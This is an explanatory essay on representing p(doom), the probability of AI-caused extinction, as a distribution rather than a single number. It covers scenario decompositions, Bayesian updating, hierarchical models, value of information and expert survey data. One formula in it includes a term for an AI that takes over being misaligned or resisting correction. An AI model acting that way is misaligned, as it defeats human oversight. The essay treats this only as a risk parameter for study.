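# Putting a probability distribution over p(doom): hierarchical models, scenario estimates and how evidence should move them

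## What p(doom) means and what a distribution over it could describe

P(doom) is a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or an equally permanent catastrophe, within a stated period. The term began as slang. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* traces it, via a 2023 New York Times article, to a Boston programmer in 2009, and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with popularizing it. People nearly always give p(doom) as one number. Some researchers think one number is a poor way to express a belief about an event with no precedent, so they put a probability distribution over it to show how uncertain the estimate is and how far new evidence might move it.

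P(doom) reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade" and added that nobody yet had a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both posts. Coxon's had over 110 million views by the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

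Much of the quarrel that followed was about what "10%" means. Axios explained that inside a laboratory the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, whereas almost nobody outside would board a plane with those odds. The software engineer Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a stated probability implies expertise and evidence, and that this one rested on neither. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, accepted that the researchers were reporting a state of mind but thought listeners could hardly know that. Most probabilities people encounter, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, come from a well-understood procedure. A client would have a right to be angry if a financial adviser quoted a 0.05% chance of ruin and later admitted to having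 guessed.

A bare "10%" doesn't show how firmly it is held. Someone who has counted ten thousand similar cases can give that number, and so can someone who would have been nearly as comfortable with 1% or 40%. But we need to know what the number is a probability of before we can ask how firm it is, and the September figure was unclear about that too.

### The outcome, the period and the conditions

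Hubinger's estimate changed as people repeated it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later wrote of a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* uses "this decade", while the article itself uses "within the next decade". L'Express attributed the 10% to Coxon.

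If the risk is the same every year, the slip over dates more than doubles the claim. A decade from September 2026 runs to September 2036, while the end of 2030 is a little over four years away. A 10% risk over the decade is then about 1% a year, or 4.4% by the end of 2030, whereas 10% by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over the full decade. If the danger grows as the systems improve, the misquotation inflates the claim even more, because less of the decade's risk falls in its early years.

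Definitions of "doom" also vary. Some people mean literal extinction, as Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes three permanent endpoints, which are irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction, from disasters that humanity could recover from. A consistent forecaster can't give extinction alone a higher probability than the three endpoints combined. Public comparisons rarely account for these differences. Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% is for extinction, whereas Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios 25% for things going "really, really badly", yet the two figures regularly appear side by side as if they answered the same question. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list such estimates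 ranging from zero to 99.9% and warn that many of the people listed never specified a period and that their definitions of doom differ. Some of that range must reflect disagreement about the future, but the list doesn't show how much.

It is possible to do better in half a sentence. The LessWrong essay *against if anyone builds it everyone dies* gives 2.6% for "misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone", which fixes the outcome and also the cause, and it treats the use of AI by people to bring about the same result as a separate matter. (It would still need a date.)

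Warnings and estimates can also depend on conditions. Hubinger was talking about future systems. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* pointed out that he called the risk from present models low and spoke for himself, not his employer. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, made his warning explicitly conditional. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. He could believe this and still have a low p(doom) if he thinks they probably won't build it that way. Low estimates can also be conditional. One reader of Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, observes that optimistic forecasters may be counting on governments to restrain the technology, in which case their optimism is no argument against restraint.

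How much a condition can do to a number is easiest to see in a formula. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes doom to be extinction or permanent disempowerment and writes its probability, within a time horizon T, as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the probability that it takes over if it arrives, p₃ the probability that an AI which has taken over is misaligned, and p₄ the probability that an aligned one nevertheless resists correction. With made-up values of 0.8, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, the total probability of doom is 8.8%, but it is 11% given that transformative AI arrives and 44% given that AI takes over. Someone who held these beliefs could honestly quote any of the three figures as their p(doom).

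### Credences, Bayes' rule and distributions over probabilities

The probabilities in this debate are credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1 that their holders could use as betting odds. For example, someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow regards ten pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if it rains.

A simple example helps explain the other terms. A bag holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides, and a player draws one without looking. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another is true, so the probability of heads given the fair coin is 0.5. Bayes' rule turns a prior, the credence held before some evidence, into a posterior, the credence held after it. In odds form, the rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than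 under the other, to give the posterior odds. If the player tosses the coin and sees heads, which is twice as probable with the two-headed coin, even odds become two to one, and the credence that the coin has two heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

A second-order distribution is a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. Suppose a player thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. The mean of this distribution is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 0.75, which is also the player's credence that the next toss will come up heads. The median is the middle value, with half the weight on either side. For three equally weighted forecasts of 1%, 2% and 30%, the median is 2% and the mean is 11%. Much of the later argument about p(doom) stems from this difference between the median and the mean.

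### An invented example: the low-risk world and the high-risk world

Here is a case built to show that gap. The numbers are invented and estimate nothing. Let the outcome be extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe caused by AI, let the period end in 2100, and assume whatever precautions people will in fact take. Someone thinks the world is one of two kinds. In a low-risk world, the probability of catastrophe is 2%, and this person gives that world a weight of 70%. In a high-risk world, the probability is 30%, and the weight is 30%. The mean is

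0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.014 + 0.090 = 0.104,

or 10.4%. The median is 2%, because more than half of the weight sits there.

The 10.4% is a weighted average, and neither world has that risk. Nine of the 10.4 percentage points come from the high-risk world, so a useful challenge to the total would target that world's 30% risk or its 30% weight rather than the 2% risk in the other world. The mean and the median also respond very differently when the weights change. Lowering the high-risk world's weight to 20% reduces the mean to 7.6% and leaves the median at 2%. Raising it to 51% increases the mean to 16.3% and the median to 30%.

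### Four things a spread may describe

So far "weight" has had no definite meaning. A chart with 70% of the weight on a p(doom) of 2% and 30% on a p(doom) of 30% could represent at least four things, and what we can conclude from it depends on which one it represents.

A distribution over p(doom) might show disagreement among experts. If seven out of ten say 2% and three say 30%, it shows what informed people believe and how far apart they are. Hanania cites a survey of this sort, from December 2024, with quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith into an interactive model, and builds its main distribution in a similar way, by fitting a curve to the estimates that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for each step. A spread of opinions can be observed, but it depends on who answered and doesn't show how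 sure any of them was. If ten experts all reply "10%, but I have very little idea", their answers have no spread.

The chart could also come from one person working with one model, in which case it shows how far the answer moves when the assumptions change within reason. Some of the uncertainty may be about the model's inputs (parameter uncertainty). For example, the modeller might get 2% by assuming that alignment is easy and 30% by assuming that it is hard. Some may be about the form of the model (structural uncertainty). *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an ongoing dispute of this second kind, over whether catastrophe requires a series of things all to go wrong or survival requires a series of things all to go right. Varying the inputs cannot settle that dispute, and a model that leaves out a route to disaster can give a narrow spread around the wrong value.

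Many readers will take the chart more ambitiously, as showing uncertainty about an objective chance. On this reading, the world has a true probability of catastrophe, much as the coin from the bag has a true probability of heads, and the distribution shows what that probability is and how well anyone knows it. This works for the coin because the player can toss it repeatedly and watch the frequency settle, but a development of superintelligence that ends in extinction happens only once. Grey and Segerie say that nobody has access to an "objective" probability of doom. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* goes further and says that a person who answers its questions is reporting a degree of belief, not estimating a quantity in the world, so a spread around the answer means being unsure of one's own beliefs. It allows that such uncertainty may not feel far-fetched where there is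 so little precedent. A more modest version of the idea seems easier to defend. Some present facts that nobody knows yet, such as how hard alignment is, may strongly affect the outcome. Then 2% and 30% are the credences a person would hold on learning those facts, and the example doesn't need objective chances.

The last reading treats the chart as a forecast of the holder's own later credence, showing how much this person expects to change their mind and by when. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also uses its distributions to indicate how far new information would shift a belief. Suppose that experiments over the next five years will reveal which of the two worlds is real. The person should then expect to end up at 2% with probability 70% and at 30% with probability 30%. Those later credences average 10.4%, which must equal the current credence of anyone who plans to update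 by Bayes' rule, because a person who expected to end up higher on average would already have reason to move up today. If no feasible experiment can tell the worlds apart, the person is just as unsure which world is real, but the forecast for five years' time is 10.4% with no spread. A credence that new evidence would hardly move is called "resilient", and it may be resilient because its holder knows a great deal or because there is nothing more to find out.

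A spread taken from one of these sources therefore cannot stand in for another without an argument. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report may disagree widely even if none of them would change their own estimate, and a curve fitted to their answers would then be a very bad guide to how next year's evidence will change any reviewer's estimate.

### Five views on what to report

Those who favour a single number hold that a decision needs only the mean. For example, the mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. Those who favour a distribution reply that a mean of 10.4% hides the split between 2% and 30%, and so hides where the risk comes from and how much there is still to learn. A scenario-by-scenario estimate gives each route to catastrophe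 its own conditional probabilities, so that people can argue about the routes separately before adding them up. Advocates of intervals doubt that the evidence supports weights as exact as 70% and 30%, and would state only a lower and an upper bound. Gold wants researchers to give their warnings without a number, and *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on any such estimate.

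## The case for a single number, and the decisions in which the spread matters

The case for reporting one number is that, for an event that can happen only once, the mean of the second-order distribution is the credence. In the invented example, anyone who puts 70% on a world with a 2% risk and 30% on a world with a 30% risk in effect already has a 10.4% credence in doom, whether or not they have done the sum. Defenders of a single number add that nothing else in the distribution could affect whether to take a bet on the event.

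### Why one bet depends only on the mean

If a ticket pays a pound when some one-off event occurs, and the event has the same two worlds and weights, the ticket is worth 2p in the low-risk world and 30p in the high-risk world. (The example uses an event other than doom because nobody would be left to collect on doom.) The ticket is worth 10.4p to someone who can't tell which world is real, and the same to someone certain that the probability is exactly 10.4%. Anyone who priced it at the median would sell it for 2p and, by their own beliefs, expect to lose 8.4p.

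Scoring rules lead to the same place. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, for example, is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. If a forecaster's distribution has mean m and the forecaster announces q, the score to expect is

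m(1 − q)² + (1 − m)q² = m(1 − m) + (q − m)².

Only the mean of the distribution, m, appears in the formula, and the expected score is lowest when the announced probability, q, equals m. In the two-world example, announcing the mean of 10.4% gives an expected score of 0.093, and announcing the median of 2% gives 0.100.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl put this in terms of lotteries in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987). One person believes in a two-stage lottery, in which a probability distribution is drawn from a hidden mixture and then an outcome is drawn from that distribution. Another believes in a one-stage lottery with the same overall odds. On a single event the two will bet identically, and no experiment can show which of them is right.

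The physicist Jaynes (1990) argued in *Probability Theory as Logic* that a probability expresses an inference about an individual case and needn't correspond to any physical tendency. On this view, a p(doom) of 10.4% describes what follows from someone's information, and it doesn't matter that the event can't be repeated. Some people object that a one-off event has no probability because there is no long run of cases in which to count how often it happens, but Jaynes rejected that requirement.

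A more practical worry is that nobody lives in the average world. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* has a related one: expert estimates vary so much that any expected utility based on a pooled probability would be hard to call credible. But a person who has to choose still has to choose. Suppose the chance of winning a game is either 1% or 49%, with even odds between them, and playing brings $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The mean chance is 25%, so the expected gain is 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20, or $5. The real chance of winning is never 25%, yet playing is the right choice for someone who doesn't mind the stakes, gets one go and can find out nothing beforehand. (How to combine the forecasts of several people is a separate dispute.)

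### The regress objection

If 10.4% fails to show how unsure its holder is, so do the 70% and 30% weights used to calculate it. The holder might think the right weight for the high-risk world is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. Those equal odds are also a guess, and could have their own distribution. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage worried that second-order probabilities would lead to an endless hierarchy.

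Adding more levels doesn't change the bet either. With a weight of 20% on the high-risk world, the mean risk is 7.6%, and with 40% it is 13.2%. The average of the two is 10.4%. Someone who cares only about one bet on one event can therefore stop at the first level, because further levels give the same number.

Pearl instead argued that higher-order probabilities are redundant. If a mental thermometer measured how certain a person is of a statement, it would give one reading at a time, so it is unclear what a second thermometer, pointed at the first, would measure. He used a football example from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti to show that an ordinary model, which assigns probabilities to events and not to other probabilities, already produces a spread. A fan thinks that a team's chance of winning depends on whether its star player is suspended (60% likely), whether the pitch is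 dry (70%) and whether the players will get a bonus (20%). Depending on those three facts, the chance of a win ranges from 40% to 70%. Its mean is 53% and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 8 percentage points. The fan then learns that the star will play and hears a weather report that favours a wet pitch by four to one. The mean rises to 55.6% and the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points.

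The philosopher Henry Kyburg reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Higher Order Probabilities*. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of several facts, and summing over the facts of no interest gives a marginal distribution. Kyburg argued that marginals of a joint distribution can always replace higher-order probabilities, even when the lower-order probabilities are frequencies in the world and the higher-order ones are degrees of belief.

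### Two replies, and what they leave open

Brian Skyrms, in *Higher Order Degrees of Belief* (1980), observed that people have beliefs about their own beliefs. If beliefs come in degrees, beliefs about beliefs should too. This answers the objection that second-order probabilities are meaningless. The regress of higher and higher levels then looks fairly harmless, because a person can stop adding levels when nothing they might learn would bear on the next one.

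Jaynes thought the extra level did something useful. In *The Ap distribution and rule of succession* (2003), a chapter of his posthumous textbook, he imagined a reasoning robot that has to search its entire memory whenever it meets a new problem. People store general conclusions and forget the details that led to them, and he wanted the robot to do the same. His device was a proposition called A_p. It asserts that the probability of A is p whatever else one may learn, or in symbols

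P(A | A_p, E) = p for any further evidence E.

The robot stores a weight for each value of p, and its credence in A is the mean of p under those weights. *The Ap Distribution*, a LessWrong essay on the idea, compares two coins. One is known to be fair, so all the weight goes on p = 0.5. The other always lands the same way, but nobody has said which, so half the weight goes on p = 0 and half on p = 1. Both coins have a 50% probability of heads on the next toss. After that toss, the probability stays at 50% for the fair coin, but for the rigged coin it is 0 or 1 from then on. The stored weights record this difference, but the 50% doesn't. In an ordinary statistics textbook, p would be the coin's unknown parameter.

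That answers the charge of redundancy well enough for coins, but doom is a harder case. It is hard to think of a state of the world in which the probability of doom would stay at 30% "whatever else one may learn", because evidence from the last hour before a catastrophe would push it close to 1. *The Ap Distribution* suggests reading A_p as the credence someone would reach after infinite evidence. For a single event, infinite evidence would include the outcome, so all the weight would move to 0 and 1. A_0.3 is therefore meaningful here only if someone specifies which evidence counts.

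Researchers on uncertainty in AI had already argued over this on their mailing list, in an exchange headed *"Higher-order" probabilities* (2001). Kathryn Laskey asked what a higher-order probability refers to, and whether using one commits a person to "true" probabilities that an all-knowing observer could report. A respondent said that Jaynes would have called such talk a fallacy, because it mistakes one's own state of information for a property of the world. In *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, Gaifman (2016) allows the "true" probability to be an objective chance, the probability an expert assigns, or the one a person will assign when they know more. The same mathematics works for all three, so a reader can't use it to work out which one a chart of p(doom) shows.

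### Three ways to split the same 10% risk

Suppose a player picks one of two kinds of urn at random and draws a ball, and the overall chance of drawing a dangerous ball is 10%. The two kinds might be nearly identical, with an even chance of a 9.9% or a 10.1% risk. They might differ more, with an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk. Or they might differ drastically, with a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk. The fair price for a bet on one draw is the same in all three cases.

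Suppose someone can pay for a safety measure. One measure halves the odds of drawing a dangerous ball from each urn, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 18. Another leaves the urns unchanged and halves the player's chance of picking the more dangerous kind of urn.

| Urns | Risk at the start | After halving the odds within every urn | After halving the chance of the more dangerous urn |
|---|---|---|---|
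| Nearly identical (9.9% or 10.1%) | 10% | 5.26% | 9.95% |
| Unequal (1% or 19%) | 10% | 5.50% | 5.50% |
| Extreme (0.1% or 99.1%) | 10% | 9.87% | 5.05% |

When the urns are extreme, working on their contents is nearly useless, while working on which urn is chosen almost halves the risk. When the urns are nearly identical, the reverse is true. A wide spread therefore doesn't show whether safety work is futile or valuable unless we also know what the spread ranges over and which part of it the work could change.

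Survey answers raise the same difficulty. Suppose a quarter of experts are almost certain that building an aligned AI is no harder than building a misaligned one, and three quarters are almost certain that it is much harder. One interpretation is that the difficulty is already fixed but unknown. Work on alignment might then achieve little, since it is either unnecessary or hopeless. But the experts could also be picturing different futures. In the hard case, anyone can build advanced AI, including groups with no alignment staff, while in the easy case only well-funded laboratories can. Governments could then do a good deal to make the easy case more likely. The survey fits both interpretations equally well. On the curve that *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* fits to its reviewers' answers, about 10% of experts put the risk above 17%, but this doesn't mean there is a 10% chance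 that we live in a world where the risk is above 17%.

De Finetti warned, as Pearl reports, that a person who chooses the conditioning facts cleverly can produce any distribution they like without changing the probability of the event. Pearl's illustration is a hidden bell that rings if and only if a coin lands heads. The probability of heads is 1 if the bell rings and 0 if it doesn't, so the distribution is as wide as possible, though its mean is still 50%. Hardly anyone who heard about the bell would feel less sure of the 50%. Pearl's remedy was to leave out the event's consequences and condition only on the direct causes of the event and of whatever people have already observed.

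That rule resolves the bell example, but it depends on a causal model and on how detailed that model is. Pearl accepted this. A model that included the exact physics of a coin toss would turn almost every 50% into a 0 or a 1, and he excluded such detail because people tossing coins can't measure it. Nobody has a comparable convention for doom. A modeller could split the risk by how hard alignment is, by which company gets there first, or by what one committee decides on a given day, and would get a different spread each time.

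### How firmly a credence is held

Once someone has named the facts, the spread shows how far the credence could move. The standard illustration uses the beta distribution, a distribution on 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b, which act like counts of events and non-events. Its mean is a/(a + b), and one further event raises the mean to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives the best-known case. It starts from a uniform prior, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and after M heads and N tails the probability of another head is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

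Beta(1, 9) and Beta(100, 900) both have a mean of 10%. If one more event occurs, the mean of Beta(1, 9) rises to 2/11, or 18.2%, while the mean of Beta(100, 900) rises to 101/1,001, or 10.1%. If the event does not occur, the means fall to 9.1% and 9.99%. The credence from Beta(100, 900) is more resilient, and two people who both say "10%" could differ this much without anyone noticing.

There are no such counts for p(doom). Laplace's rule assumes a series of trials that share one unknown probability, but the first doom would end the series and leave nobody to record it, so the record could only ever contain non-events. Even those are doubtful trials, because a year without doom under today's systems is weak evidence about a year with superintelligence. Applying the rule anyway, after ten years without doom, would give 1/12, or 8.3%, for the next year and almost 48% for the next decade, but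 both figures come entirely from the uniform prior and the number of years counted.

A forecaster who gives p(doom) as Beta(1, 9) is using imaginary counts to describe the shape of a belief. Any evidence that moves that belief will be indirect, such as an experiment on whether a training method works. The forecaster has to judge how strongly such evidence bears on doom, because the beta distribution doesn't specify it.

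A medical case that Pearl takes from the statistician David Spiegelhalter is closer to p(doom), since a particular patient either has the disease or doesn't. A patient at a specialist clinic has a 10% chance of gastric cancer, based only on how common the disease is among people referred there. The specialist may be unwilling to act on that figure. After many questions it may still be 10%, but further questions would no longer change it much, and an endoscopy (an examination with a camera) may now be reasonable. Pearl then adds a patient who refuses to answer anything. Questions won't change this patient's 10% either, but the specialist is no surer of it. In Pearl's view, confidence depends on how many different explanations remain open, whether or not anyone is about to get an answer.

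A p(doom) could be stuck at 10% for the same reason as the silent patient's probability, if nobody can observe the important facts before superintelligence exists.

### What it is worth to find out first

The specialist's questions are useful because the answers might change the treatment. Economists call the gain from such answers the value of information. In the example of the low-risk and high-risk worlds, suppose doom is a loss of 100 units and a precaution that removes the risk completely is a loss of 12. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 10.4, which is less than 12, so someone who acts on the mean won't take the precaution.

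Suppose instead that a study can reveal which world is real before anyone has to decide. In the low-risk world the expected loss from doing nothing is 2, so the precaution isn't worth buying. In the high-risk world doing nothing has an expected loss of 30, so it is. The expected loss is now

0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 1.4 + 3.6 = 5.0.

The study is worth up to 5.4 units, nearly half the cost of the precaution. Someone whose 10.4% couldn't be split in this way by any feasible study should pay nothing for research. Both people would give the same p(doom) and accept the same bets, but a government choosing between research and immediate precautions would need to know whose estimate it was using.

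A wide spread doesn't guarantee that research is worth paying for. A precaution that costs 1 unit is worth buying in both worlds, and one that costs 35 is worth buying in neither, so the study's result can change the decision only when the cost is between 2 and 30. The study is most valuable, at about 5.9 units, when the precaution costs 10.4, because buying and not buying would then be equally good choices without it.

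Real studies also make mistakes. If this one identifies the right world only four times in five, an alarming result raises the risk to 19.7%, which justifies the precaution, while a reassuring result lowers it to 4.7%, which is too low to justify it. The expected loss is then 7.5, and the value of the study falls from 5.4 to 2.9. The study is also worth less if people face some of the danger while they wait for the result, and it is worth nothing if the result arrives too late for the precaution to work. Lateness seems a serious problem for AI, since some of the most informative evidence may come from the systems people are worried about.

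A defender of the single number can accept all this arithmetic. It uses ordinary credences about which world is real and what a study would find, much as Pearl recommended, and at the moment of choice the decision-maker still compares one mean with one cost. But the defender has to give up the idea that 10.4% is all anyone needs to report, because a funder deciding whether to pay for the study needs the risk in each world, the weights on those worlds and some account of what the study would show.

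### Uncertain yearly risks

Even when no new evidence will arrive, the mean can mislead if people use it as a hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe in one year, given survival until then. With a known, constant hazard rate of 1%, the probability of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6%. If the rate is constant but unknown, with an even chance of being 0.1% or 1.9%, the mean rate is still 1%, but the probability of surviving the century is 52.6%, the average of 90.5% at the lower rate and 14.7% at the higher one.

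The cumulative risk is therefore 63.4% in the first case and 47.4% in the second. Compounding the average rate overstates the risk in the second case because the two rates compound separately. At 1.9% a year, the world has probably ended by the fortieth year, and later years add risk only if it has survived. The constant annual rate that would give the same 52.6% chance of survival is about 0.64%, well below the mean of 1%.

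For anyone betting on doom within the century, 47.4% is still the only number that matters. It can't be calculated from "1% a year", even though 1% is the correct credence for the first year. Over a decade the difference is small, with a risk of 9.6% at a known 1% rate and 9.2% at the unknown rate. The gap grows over longer periods because long survival is more likely at the lower of the two possible rates. Calculated from today, the risk in year 101, given survival until then, is about 0.35%, although neither possible rate has changed.

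All of that assumes that the rate depends on something lasting, such as how hard alignment is. If the rate were instead redrawn at random every year, with an even chance of 0.1% or 1.9%, each year's risk would be 1% regardless of what came before, and survival would fall back to 36.6%. A chart of the two rates looks the same in both cases, so a forecaster who gives a yearly rate needs to say how long a good or bad rate would last, or give the cumulative risk instead.

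## The case for a distribution: building a hierarchical model of the risk

A funder may need to know both the risk in each possible world and how likely each world is, and a hierarchical model keeps the two separate. It draws its parameters from a further distribution with its own parameters, so a forecaster can state doubts about the outcome, the inputs and the whole approach separately. People who want p(doom) as a distribution argue that forecasters have all these doubts anyway, and that critics can correct only the ones somebody has written down.

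### From the outcome to the rival models

An example with invented numbers shows the levels. The bottom level is the outcome X, doom by 2100. The next level is the risk of X under a particular account of how doom would happen. Suppose a modeller thinks two things have to go wrong. Someone must deploy a misaligned AI capable of taking over, which has probability a, and people must then fail to stop it, which has probability b. Under this account the risk is a × b.

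The modeller doesn't know a or b, so the next level gives each a distribution, say Beta(2, 8), with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If a and b vary independently, the mean risk is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But they probably vary together, because both failures are more likely if alignment is hard. A hierarchical model can allow for this by making both depend on a shared parameter for how hard alignment is. In the extreme case, where a and b are always equal, the mean risk rises to 5.5%.

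Another modeller thinks that humanity survives only if several things go right, and gets a mean risk of 30%. The top level puts weights on the two accounts and leaves some weight for the possibility that both are wrong. Suppose the two-failure account gets 60%, its rival gets 25%, and "neither" gets 15%, with a guessed risk of 10% in that last branch. The total is

0.60 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.024 + 0.075 + 0.015 = 0.114,

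or 11.4%. In general,

P(X) = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₀r₀,

where each m is the mean risk under one model after averaging over its parameters, each w is the weight on that branch, and r₀ is the risk if every model on the list is wrong.

Halving the risk under the two-failure account lowers the total only to 10.2%. Dropping the rival account, and splitting its weight between the other two branches in proportion to their existing weights, lowers it to 5.2%. The weakest numbers are the 15% and the 10% in the last branch, because by definition no model supports them.

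### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to treat that last branch, using as their test case the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argued, it has given only the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. With A standing for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "it is not", the full probability is

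P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divided an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid, the theory might be Newtonian mechanics, the model a list of the bodies whose gravity counts, and the calculations the computer run that predicts the path. If arithmetic slips have nothing to do with whether the theory and the model are adequate,

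P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct).

They also looked for base rates of error. One analysis of medical journals implied that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. The true rate of serious flaws must be higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where an arithmetic mistake can kill someone, staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

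Ord and colleagues thought the correction mattered mainly for tiny probabilities. If the argument itself gives 10%, allowing for a flaw may change the answer only to 10.001%. That holds when a flaw is very unlikely, but theories of how superintelligence would behave have nothing like the record of Newtonian mechanics. Suppose someone gives the theory behind a p(doom) argument an 80% chance of being adequate, the model a 75% chance if the theory is adequate, and the arithmetic a 99% chance of being correct. The argument is then sound with probability 59%. If it gives a 10% risk, the total is 6.3% when r₀, the risk if the argument fails, is 1%, and 18.1% when r₀ is 30%. A possible flaw can therefore move a moderate p(doom) in either direction, and whoever makes the estimate has to choose r₀ without a model.

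A second, independent argument reduces the problem, because both failing is less likely than either one failing. But independent arguments about AI are hard to find. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* warns against counting the arguments for a position, since they nearly always share assumptions.

### A curve fitted to three answers

Modellers often use surveys to set the parameters of such a model. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. They responded in December 2024, and the results were published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and about 10% of the recipients replied. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent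 and severe disempowerment of humanity, without setting a deadline. Hanania reports the quartiles of the answers as 1%, 10% and 25%.

If three experts gave estimates of 1%, 10% and 25%, their plain average would be 12%. Many modellers would convert the estimates to logits before averaging them. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and on this scale, a move from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as a move from 1% to 10%. The three logits are −4.60, −2.20 and −1.10. Their average is −2.63, which converts back to 6.7%.

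A bell curve fitted to the three logits is centred at −2.63 and has a standard deviation of 1.79. Converted back to probabilities, it becomes a logit-normal distribution with a median of 6.7% and a mean of about 15%. The mean is higher than the experts' plain average because a fifth of the curve lies above 25%, the highest answer any of the three gave. The mean is also sensitive to how the standard deviation is calculated. The figure of 1.79 comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by two, as statisticians usually do with a sample of three. Dividing by three instead gives 1.46, which lowers the mean to 12.3%.

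The actual survey answers provide a check. Researchers who got the question above gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Portfolio also combines answers from 1,489 respondents across three versions of the question. The table below shows the combined answers, except for the median, which is for the single version.

| | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more | Share at 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
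| Researchers' answers | 10% | 18.2% | 51% | 26% |
| Curve fitted to three answers | 6.7% | 14.6% | 40% | 20% |
| Curve through the outer quartiles | 5.5% | 18.2% | 40% | 25% |

The curve fitted to three answers is too low and too narrow. About a quarter of the real respondents were below 1% and about a quarter above 25%, and treating the quartiles as three people leaves out both groups. A curve with its quartiles at 1% and 25% gets the mean right, but its median is little more than half the real one. No logit-normal can match all three quartiles, because on the logit scale its outer quartiles must be equally far from its median, and here 1% is 2.40 logits below 10% while 25% is only 1.10 above it.

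### The next answer, the average and the risk

Even a perfectly fitted curve would describe only what the next researcher is likely to say. People often read such curves as showing the uncertainty about the experts' average or about the risk itself, but those are different distributions.

AI Impacts' previous survey, from 2023, shows how much easier it is to estimate the average answer than to predict the next researcher's answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarizes the answers from the 1,321 researchers who got the same question. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so the next researcher's answer could be almost anything up to 70%. The standard error of the mean, however, is 23 divided by the square root of 1,321, or 0.63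 points, which gives a 95% interval of 15.0% to 17.4%. If a hundred times as many researchers had answered in the same way, that interval would have narrowed to 16.1% to 16.3%, but the next answer would have been just as hard to predict, and nobody would have learned anything more about superintelligence.

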